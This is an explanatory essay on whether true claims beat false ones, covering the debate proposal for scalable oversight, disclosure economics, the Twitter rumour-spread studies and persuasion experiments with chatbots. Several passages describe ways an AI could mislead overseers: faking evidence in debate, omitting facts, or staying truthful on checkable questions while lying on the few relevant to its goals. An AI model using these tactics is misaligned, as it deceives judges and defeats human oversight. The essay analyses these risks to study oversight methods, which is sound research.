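# Do true claims outcompete false ones? The evidence and what it means for AI oversight

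## The claim that truth wins, and the oversight methods that rely on it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. A chemist who asks a model to propose drug molecules, for example, may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks just as good. Several proposals try to solve this problem by making claims compete. Two AI systems argue in front of a person, a crowd rates each answer, or traders bet on it, and the supervisor accepts whichever claim wins. These methods help only if the winning claim is usually true.

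The idea that truth wins is much older than computers. The poet John Milton, in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against the licensing of books, asked who ever knew truth "put to the worse, in a free and open encounter". A few pages later, he conceded that to eyes dimmed by prejudice, truth can at first look less plausible than many errors. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people see a truth more clearly after its "collision with error". But he also called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, pointing out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and the authorities put it down. He thought truth's advantage was that people keep rediscovering a true opinion until it reappears in a tolerant period. That takes ages, so it is little use to a supervisor who has to accept or reject an answer today.

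In 1919 the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes put the argument in economic terms, writing that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Lawyers came to call this the marketplace of ideas. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) cites a count of 126 Supreme Court opinions that allude to the concept, and a legal scholar's view that almost everyone rejects its assumptions.

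The version of this claim that matters for AI comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), whose central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is narrower than Milton's claim because it concerns two players under fixed rules in front of a judge, and it could hold even if lies were popular everywhere else. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Most people seem to expect something like it in ordinary life. In a survey experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, participants thought a listener would believe the same message 19 to 26 percentage points more often when it was true, though this expectation could be wrong.

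### Four meanings of "outcompete"

A claim can beat a rival in at least four ways:

- It spreads further, meaning that more people pass it on.
- It persuades more of the people who meet it.
- It survives correction, so that people still believe it after hearing the case against it.
- A voting or pricing rule selects it.

A claim can easily win in one of these senses and lose in another. For example, ten thousand people might repost a false rumour that their town's tap water is unsafe, mostly just in case, though few of them believe it. The water company's test results might get three hundred reposts and convince nearly everyone who reads them. The rumour would have spread further, but the test results would have been more persuasive. A site that ranks posts by reposts would put the rumour first, while a site that ranks them by readers' accuracy ratings would put the test results first. If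 half the readers had forgotten the test a month later and gone back to worrying, the rumour would also have survived correction.

Experiments find similar gaps. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, participants were much worse at telling true headlines from false ones when asked whether they would share them than when asked whether they were accurate. Asking participants to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline beforehand nearly tripled how well their sharing choices separated true from false. Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, compared true and false messages in a controlled setting. Their preprint, *Truth Wins*, reports that true messages did better on both persuasion and sharing. Perceived truth mainly drove persuasion, while positive emotion and social engagement mainly drove sharing. Song, Chae and Groeling (2026), in *Longitudinal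 dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, ran two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants and found that when a fact-check changes someone's mind, the change is often temporary.

AI oversight depends mostly on persuading a judge and on selection by a rule. Evidence about how claims spread is less directly relevant, because nobody proposes accepting an AI system's answer based on how many people share it.

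### Debate, crowd evaluation and markets

In debate, two AI systems give their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, the person or model who decides which claim to accept, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains exactly what the other loses, and developers train the debaters to win. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. Truth is supposed to have its advantage at the reply: a false statement has a flaw somewhere, the opponent has every reason to find it, and the judge only has to recognise the flaw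 once somebody points to it. (In an idealised mathematical version, this lets a judge settle questions far too large to check directly.)

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it, then decides whether to accept that answer. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the judge's position. Debate therefore has to improve on roughly what chatbot users do now.

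Crowd evaluation asks many people to rate the same claim and combines their ratings, which is the step that gives truth its advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest a simple version, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, to counter judges' tendency to believe what they want to believe. If each of eleven people is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate. Independence matters as much as accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro make the equivalent point about news, arguing that a rational listener who hears enough informative evidence will end up believing the truth, provided the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. Ten newspapers reprinting one wire story count as one piece.

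Prediction markets sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a claim turns out true and nothing if it does not. People read the price as a probability. A trader who knows that the claim is true and sees a price of 30 cents can make 70 cents per contract, and the buying pushes the price up. This gives truth an advantage only because the trader expects the organisers to settle the question correctly. AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists "market making", a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, among the oversight protocols related to debate. In market making, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and another earns reward for arguments that move the prediction. The person's final opinion takes the place of the organisers' decision, so any errors in that opinion carry over into the method's results.

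### When competition reveals the truth

Economists have worked out fairly precisely when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who have a stake in the decision. The standard reference is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). Learning the truth depends mostly on three conditions: the parties can back their statements with evidence they cannot fake, some party gains by exposing a falsehood, and the decision-maker is suspicious of what the parties leave unsaid.

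For example, a buyer is considering a furnace that costs $600, $700, $800 or $900 a year to run, and thinks the four figures equally likely. The seller has a laboratory certificate with the true figure and can show or hide it, but cannot forge one. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) also uses the setting of a furnace buyer.

A trusting buyer who sees no certificate assumes the average, $750. Sellers of the two cheaper-to-run furnaces show their certificates, the other two stay quiet, and some buyers get a $900 furnace believing it is a $750 one. A sceptical buyer infers that a seller with a $600 or $700 certificate would have shown it, so a missing certificate means $800 or $900, or $850 on average. But then a seller with an $800 certificate does better to show it too, so only the seller with a $900 certificate stays quiet. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer always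 learns the running cost, even without a competing seller. Consistent with this, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties know and want.

Suppose the trusting buyer also hears from a rival seller who has a copy of the certificate. The original seller gains by showing it if the true figure is below $750, and the rival gains by showing it if the figure is above $750. Either way, someone profits from correcting the buyer, so the buyer doesn't need to be clever. Debate is attractive because opposed interests can substitute in this way for a judge's own knowledge and strategic sense.

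The first condition fails if anyone can print a convincing certificate. The seller then always claims $600 and the rival always claims $900, so the buyer learns nothing from either and is back at $750. Irving and colleagues accept this limit for debate, which works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes a later version of debate in which the debaters support factual claims with things the judge can check, such as quotations, scientific papers or code that runs.

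Drop the second, and competition can even hide information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal who benefits from its own drug or reveal nothing:

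| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company reveals nothing | sells to 25% of patients | sells to 40% |
| Company reveals | sells to 20% | sells to 34% |

Whatever the rival does, a company sells more by keeping quiet, so both keep quiet, although both would sell more if both revealed. If each company can publish evidence about the *other's* drug, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Disclosure therefore requires at least one competitor that is able and willing to expose the other. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, adding informed parties can leave the decision-maker worse off.

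A buyer can safely drop scepticism as long as the rival contradicts the seller on everything that matters. But suppose both firms know that a heat pump would be cheaper than either furnace. Neither gains by mentioning it, and the trusting buyer never asks. Neither firm has lied, and lying might not have worked any better, given the finding in Allen, Tohidi and colleagues' *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (2025). A sceptical buyer would at least notice that both salesmen talked only about furnaces. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a weakness of scepticism. If some honest sellers have no certificate, silence no longer proves that a seller is hiding something, so the seller of a $900 furnace can stay silent and pass for one of them.

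One of the games in the debate proposal meets all three conditions. Two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he leaves it covered, the judge can conclude that Alice is right. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play, though they left a proper experiment for later.

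The economic models also assume that the judge has unlimited patience and wants to know the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that in their model nobody can drown out the others with useless messages, which is optimistic when the judge is a tired person reading a long transcript. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, show that when readers share a belief and like to see it confirmed, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition lowers the price of news without making it more accurate.

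### What a fair test needs

The relevant quantity is the truth advantage, which is how much better a claim does, given equal skill and effort on both sides, because it is true. If true claims win because honest people prepare more carefully, they could lose that advantage once someone trains a capable model to argue for the false side.

Equal effort is hard to arrange. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, because human debaters who choose their own sides might both tell the truth. Even then, the rules can favour one side. In their experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns to reveal pixels, six in all, to an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in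 advance and 74.4% if the liar did not. Without that requirement, the honest player won 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a similar bias towards the second speaker in debates between language models, so a test that does not swap sides and speaking order may be measuring the effect of the order.

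A further difficulty, raised by Carro and colleagues, is that a model arguing for a false answer may sincerely believe it, in which case it isn't lying and may argue as well as its opponent. They measured four models' beliefs on 300 moral and opinion questions, then held debates on the 145 for which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, although a model that graded the arguments against each other preferred those in which the debater argued against its own view. The persuasiveness result supports the idea that lying is hard. But the questions had no correct answers, so the result concerns belief rather than truth, and a model with confident false beliefs would presumably have the same advantage.

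A test therefore also needs ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenters know independently of the judge. One common design uses reading-comprehension questions about a long story. The debaters have the whole story but the judge sees only the passages they quote, so the experimenters can know the answer when the judge does not. Such questions may be unrepresentative, because scalable oversight is for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that without an objective answer, a model acting as judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Bowman's plan is to train judges on questions with checkable answers and then move them to harder ones, though he called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over.

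Finally, the experimenters must not pick claims because people were already disputing them. Suppose that true and false rumours spread equally well, and one in ten of each kind becomes popular. Fact-checkers investigate false rumours only once they are popular, but investigate true ones whenever somebody complains, whether or not they are popular. In their files, every false rumour is popular but only about a tenth of the true ones are, so false rumours appear ten times as likely to become popular. Selection can also distort tests of persuasion, because true claims that attract a dispute are often the ones that sound false. A sample full of them will make truth look less persuasive than it is. Both problems arise in any study that takes its claims from fact-checkers' archives, including the one behind the field's best-known finding, that false news travelled further than true news on Twitter.

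## True and false rumours on Twitter

That finding comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. With data and funding from Twitter, they collected about 126,000 rumour cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. A cascade is an original post and the unbroken chain of reposts that follows from it. If ten people each tweet the same rumour independently and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades of one person each.

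Six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied the verdicts and agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. Vosoughi and colleagues found the cascades by searching Twitter for replies that linked to a fact-checker's site. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets.

### How far the rumours travelled

The size of a cascade is the number of people in it. Its depth is the number of retweet steps from the original post to the most distant retweet, and its breadth is the largest number of people at any one step. Suppose Ana posts a rumour. Ben, Chloe and Dev retweet her, and Emma retweets Ben. That cascade has a size of five, a depth of two and a breadth of three.

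False cascades were larger, deeper and broader than true ones in every category of news, and the difference was greatest for politics. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went deeper than ten steps, while some false ones reached 19.

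Accounts with many followers don't explain the difference, because the people who spread false rumours had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently. After controlling for these and similar characteristics of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false rumour than a true one. (The estimate comes from a logistic regression, so strictly it is a 70% increase in the odds, which is close to the increase in probability if retweets are rare.) Bots don't explain the difference either, because they sped up true and false rumours about equally, and the main conclusions held whether or not the analysis included them.

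Vosoughi and colleagues favour novelty as the explanation. They sampled about 25,000 tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumour. They used a statistical model to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, then measured how far each rumour's mixture was from that of the tweets the user could have seen. False rumours were further away than true ones. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

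This evidence is suggestive at best. Vosoughi and colleagues say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets, or that it is the only reason people share false news more. Their measure of novelty is also crude. The model would treat "The mayor has resigned" and "the mayor has not resigned" as about equally novel because they are about the same topics. Other papers emphasise emotion, including *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* and *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), which uses data from the Chinese platform Weibo.

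Whichever explanation is right, the comparison doesn't hold skill and effort equal. Someone who invents a rumour can make it as surprising or infuriating as they like, while someone reporting a real event is limited to what happened. A true claim that was just as surprising might spread just as well. The result therefore shows how true and false rumours fared as people actually wrote them, but it is weaker evidence about whether being false in itself helps a claim spread.

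### Larger cascades with the same shape

Depth and breadth both depend on size. A cascade of five people can't be ten steps deep, and a cascade of 50,000 people will almost certainly be deep or broad. So if false cascades are larger, they will also tend to be deeper and broader, even if they otherwise spread in the same way as true ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same Twitter data by comparing true and false cascades of equal size. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The same method did find differences in shape between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, so it can detect them when they exist. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, which is how likely a person who sees a post is to share it.

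A simple model called a branching process shows how much infectiousness alone can affect the number of people who share a rumour. Suppose everyone has ten followers, and each follower of someone who posts a rumour retweets it with a probability of 4%. Each post then produces 0.40 retweets on average, a number we can call R. A cascade starts with one person, has R people on average at the first step, R² at the second, and so on. Its mean size is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R) as long as R is below 1. With R = 0.40, the mean size is 1.7 people. If people are 70% more likely to retweet, R rises to 0.68 and the mean size rises to 3.1.

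The gap is much larger far from the original post. The average number of people at the tenth step is R¹⁰, which is about 0.0001 when R is 0.40 and about 0.021 when R is 0.68. A 70% difference in how readily each person retweets therefore makes the number at the tenth step about 200 times as large. The real figures for Twitter are surely messier, but fairly similar individual choices could still result in only false rumours going 19 steps deep.

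The same model shows why cascades of equal size can look alike. In a three-person cascade, either two followers retweet the original post, or one follower retweets it and then one of that person's followers does, forming a chain. If each person has ten followers, the first pattern can arise in 45 ways and the second in 100. In all 145 cases, 30 followers saw the rumour, two retweeted it and 28 didn't, so the cases are equally likely. About 69% of three-person cascades will therefore be chains, whatever the retweet probability is.

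None of this overturned the finding that false cascades were larger. Juul and Ugander's explanation depends on that finding, since it attributes the false cascades' greater depth and breadth to their size. A journalist at The Atlantic misreported the reanalysis as a refutation of the original study and later corrected the error. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), which analysed individual retweets instead of whole cascades, also found that false rumours drew more retweets.

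The reanalysis does matter for what anyone can do about false rumours. In an article from Stanford University (2021), Ugander argued that it would be ineffective for a platform to put warnings on posts that had been passed along many times, or to restrict a few big accounts, because both measures would slow true and false news equally. The measures would make more sense if false rumours spread in unusually long chains or depended on those accounts. Ugander preferred to make false news less infectious, for instance by prompting people to think about accuracy.

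The measurements of shape have another weakness, because platforms such as Twitter typically attribute every retweet to the original poster, even when the person retweeting found the post through somebody else. Suppose Ana posts a rumour, Ben retweets it, and then Chloe, who follows them both, retweets it too. The cascade is one step deep if Chloe got the rumour from Ana, but two if she got it from Ben. Researchers have to guess which happened, usually from who follows whom and when each person posted. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) found that the choice of assumptions changes the measured properties of cascades, and that the potential for error grows with cascade size.

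The 19-step cascades are therefore partly a product of the reconstruction. Size and the time a rumour took to reach 1,500 people are more reliable, because measuring them only requires counting the people who retweeted. Juul and Ugander also did not overturn the size difference, so it is the part of the original result worth relying on.

### Which rumours got counted

The main dataset included only rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, which alone could make false rumours look more contagious than they are. A cascade also entered the data only if somebody replied with a link to a fact-check, and people may be more likely to do this when a false tweet has already spread widely.

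Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated the objection and built a second sample. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and discarded every rumour that any of the six organisations had already investigated. Three undergraduates then independently checked the remaining rumours on the web and agreed on the verdict for 90% of 13,240 cascades. Among the cascades they agreed on, false ones were again larger, deeper, broader and faster than true ones.

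This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choice of claims does not explain the whole difference. It also addresses the second filter, because nobody could reply with a fact-check that didn't exist. But the effect in this sample was modest for most cascades. For any given size, the shares of false and true cascades that exceeded it differed by at most 13 percentage points. The dramatic differences were among the few cascades that became very large.

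The check cannot show that falsehood in general spreads better than truth. The program looked for tweets that resembled rumours, and most true statements on Twitter, such as football scores and notices of late trains, don't resemble rumours and are never investigated. Both samples compare true rumours with false ones, and true rumours may not be typical of true claims. The second sample also covers only one year, and the number of false rumours in the main dataset reached one of its peaks at the end of that year.

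Counting by cascade also leaves out one way true claims do well. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, meaning more than 1,000 people had posted the claim without retweeting it from each other. Suppose 2,000 people independently post a true rumour and 500 post a false one. With the average cascade sizes from the branching example, the true rumour involves about 3,300 people and the false one about 1,600, although the average false cascade is nearly twice as large. An earlier Facebook study of about 4,000 rumours, by Friggeri and colleagues, found that true rumours got more shares on average than false ones, with little difference in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge this result but consider it less than definitive, because the sample was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013.

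Results from other settings are mixed. On Weibo, *Anger makes fake news viral online* found that false news, as on Twitter, spread more from person to person and less by broadcast from a single account than true news did. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chile's 2019 protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that false content took two hours to reach a size that true content took six hours to reach, but several of its differences in depth, size and breadth were not statistically significant. On Facebook during the 2020 US election, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024) found that misinformation spread more slowly than other posts. The size difference on Twitter looks real, but it comes from rumours on one platform over one decade and doesn't seem to hold for people in general.

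### Seeing a claim and believing it

False rumours don't fill most people's feeds, even though they spread so well. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured what all active adult US users of the two platforms saw. It counted a page, group, website or account as untrustworthy if Meta, which owns both platforms, had penalised it at least twice for posts that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated as misinformation. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

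According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), 23% of Facebook users accounted for 80% of all exposure to untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, those sources made up at least 14% of what they saw. Most of the exposure to untrustworthy sources came from sources users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshares. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation on Facebook relied on a small number of very active users, whose posts still reached millions through long chains of reshares.

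This is consistent with the Twitter results. False posts can spread much more readily than true ones and still be a small part of what people read, because people post so much that is true, or neither true nor false, like holiday photos.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues then tested whether exposure to untrustworthy sources changes beliefs. Around the 2020 election, from 24 September to 23 December, they removed posts by such sources from the feeds of half of the more than 15,000 people who had agreed to take part. This cut exposure in the feed by about 70%. They had specified ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarisation and trust in the media. They found no measurable effect on any of them, even among people who had previously seen the most content from these sources.

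This is the best experiment on the question so far, but its treatment was weak. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, describes its limits in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experimenters removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Meta was also running emergency measures against falsehoods for all users at the time, so the comparison group's feeds had fewer falsehoods than usual. And the study could count only sources that fact-checkers had flagged. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

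Giving up a false belief is also different from never forming one. Someone who has followed a conspiracy page for years won't necessarily change their mind because its posts stop appearing in October. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the experimenters, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that the people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may be why they look for it. If so, the experiment mostly shows that people who are already convinced don't change their minds within three months when a little of what they read is removed. It doesn't show how persuasive a false claim is to someone who sees it for the first time.

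The other recent evidence comes from surveys that followed the same people over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports two such panels, one during the 2020 election and another during the pandemic. Before each round of questions, the researchers picked true and false news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. They then asked people which claims were true. Tracking software recorded how long 624 participants in the first panel and 1,010 in the second spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

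On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants averaged about 0.75 at telling true claims from false ones. They did not get significantly worse when they spent more time on any of the four platforms. People who *reported* using YouTube more did very slightly better, as did people who reported using Twitter more in the pandemic panel, but these relationships were not significant in the tracking data. The main limitation is that Li and colleagues measured time on a platform, not which claims a person saw there, so an hour of cooking videos counted the same as an hour of vaccine rumours.

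Some studies do find effects on belief. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook came to believe three false claims modestly less, but knew less about current events. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) cites a newer experiment on X (formerly Twitter), where the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. Overall, the effects on belief seem to be small and to vary by platform, and they are certainly much smaller than the size of the cascades would suggest.

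### Attention as an oversight signal

The 3 million people in the Twitter data were choosing what to share. Nobody asked them whether the rumours were true, and most of them lost nothing if they passed on a false one. The Twitter results are therefore weak evidence against debate or any other method in which a judge has to decide what is true. They are much stronger evidence against using attention as a substitute for a judge, for instance by rewarding an AI system when users forward its answers, or by treating the most-shared answer to a question as the best one.

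The problem is worst when the signal includes only the biggest successes. In the branching example, if true posts outnumbered false ones fifty to one, false posts would account for under 4% of all the people who take part in cascades, but about 80% of the people retweeting at the tenth step would be passing on a false post. An overseer who looked only at the posts that had travelled furthest would therefore see mostly falsehood, even though most of what people shared was true. Leaderboards and trending lists are closer to this than to a view of everything shared, because they show only the top few items.

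The overseer also couldn't correct for this by studying how a claim spread. True and false cascades of the same size have nearly the same shape, so a program that used retweet patterns to detect falsehoods would mostly measure popularity, flagging true stories that had gone viral and missing false ones that hadn't.

These figures also treat the posts as fixed, but rewards change what people write. Clementson argues that ranking by engagement teaches people which posts spread, so what they post shifts over time even if no reader's beliefs change. People learn this slowly and have other reasons for posting. A model trained directly to get shares could try far more variations, and it would have no other objective unless its developers added one. If people share what surprises them, the model would learn to give surprising answers, even though the true answers to most questions are not very surprising.

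True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, so the number of people who post a claim independently might be better evidence of its truth than the number who repost it. This only works if the posts are independent, and anyone with a thousand fake accounts can make posts look independent. Vosoughi and colleagues didn't test whether the count predicts truth after allowing for such fakes, so it is only a guess that it would.

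## One-sided persuasion by people and chatbots

Experiments come closer than the Twitter data to holding persuaders' skill equal. Researchers randomly assign people or chatbots to argue with true or false material, or for a right or wrong answer, and measure how much the audience's views change.

### Messages made only of truth or only of falsehood

Fay and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 4,607 participants. Writers had to convince readers of a claim in a short message in two of the experiments, and attract as much attention as possible in the other two. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each pair, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, wrote them in the other. Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that some writers had to use information they believed to be true,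 some had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked. A separate group of people then rated the messages.

In all four experiments, true messages were more persuasive than false ones and were shared more. False messages often left readers less convinced of the claim than before. The advantage in sharing may be less secure than the advantage in persuasion, because a liar can also write the cheerful, sociable messages that people like to share.

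Writers who were free to choose whether to be accurate mostly told the truth, and readers rated their messages nearly as truthful as those of writers told to be accurate. They were slightly less truthful when they aimed to attract attention, but this didn't increase engagement. People may therefore have had much more practice at honest persuasion than at dishonest persuasion, in which case the honest and dishonest writers weren't equally skilled. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, so practice is probably not the whole explanation, though developers also train chatbots to be truthful.

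A bigger limitation is that the false side was allowed to use *only* falsehoods. Suppose a campaigner wants the council to close a swimming pool. An honest writer can cite last year's repair bill of £200,000, but a writer confined to falsehoods has to invent a bill or an accident, which readers may find implausible. A real campaigner who wanted to mislead people would cite the genuine bill and leave out the grant that paid for most of it. The experiments show that falsehoods alone persuade badly, but they don't test misleading arguments that use true facts.

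A larger set of ratings supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* collected almost 41,000 ratings of true and false statements about the climate. Participants agreed less with the false statements and found them less persuasive. When the statements used rhetorical persuasion techniques, the gap in persuasiveness shrank from 1.05 to 0.85 points on the rating scale, because the techniques made the true statements less persuasive and barely changed the false ones. People already know something about the climate, so much of the gap may come from participants recognising falsehoods they had met before, which an overseer can't count on when judging a new claim.

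### Steering people through a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the dishonest side could say whatever it liked. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

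A follow-up used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | No persuader | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 (+7.8) | 62.4 (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 (+12.2) | 55.1 (−15.1) |
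| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3 | 83.6 (+8.3) | 57.8 (−17.5) |

Human persuaders did exactly as much harm as good, and both models did more harm than good. But this comparison is biased against truth because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who are right 70% of the time have more room to get worse than to improve. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, so truth looks roughly twice as effective by this measure.

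That calculation isn't decisive either. Accuracy would also be 70% if 40% of quiz takers knew an answer for certain and the other 60% guessed. If persuasion works only on the guessers, accuracy can rise or fall by at most 30 points, and the raw changes in the table are the fair comparison. Using questions that people get right half the time would avoid the problem, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Until someone tests this, the safest reading is that truth had a small advantage in the quiz, if any.

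Quiz takers resisted bad advice more often than not, choosing the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. They also learned as the quiz went on. Their compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its right advice didn't fall significantly. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers later complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such drop.

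True claims therefore gain some advantage when a judge deals with the same adviser repeatedly and can sometimes tell that the adviser is wrong. In the quiz, though, the persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so quiz takers had many chances to catch them. An AI system would keep its credibility if it told the truth on every question the judge could check and lied only on the few others relevant to its goals.

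### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct comparison comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each then chatted for five to ten minutes with an AI that the experimenters had randomly assigned to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Unsure participants are useful because they can move in either direction and are in roughly the position of a judge who hasn't made up their mind.

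Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by just under 14 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI debunked it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points with promotion and fell by 12.9 with debunking.

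Debunking and promotion also differed in how their effects were distributed, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 8% that far. Promotion produced more small shifts, persuading many people that there might be something in the theory, whereas debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared again in Study 4.

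This could matter more for oversight than the averages do. Suppose a judge starts at 50 and acts only when their belief falls below 10 or rises above 90. That takes a shift of more than 40 points, and in Study 1 debunking produced about twice as many shifts of that size. Requiring high confidence might therefore give truth an advantage that it lacks on average, but it would leave most questions undecided.

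The study may understate truth's advantage because some of the theories may not be false. Participants chose their own, and one common topic was the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains an open question. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little support, though they acknowledge that some are true. If participants picked plausible theories, the AI promoting them had a stronger case than a liar normally would.

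Participants in the first two studies also *preferred* the AI that promoted the theory. In Study 1 they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. (Costello and colleagues' pooled analysis of all four studies states the reverse, that participants rated the debunking AI higher. This conflicts with their own abstract and discussion, so only the ratings from the individual studies are safe to use.)

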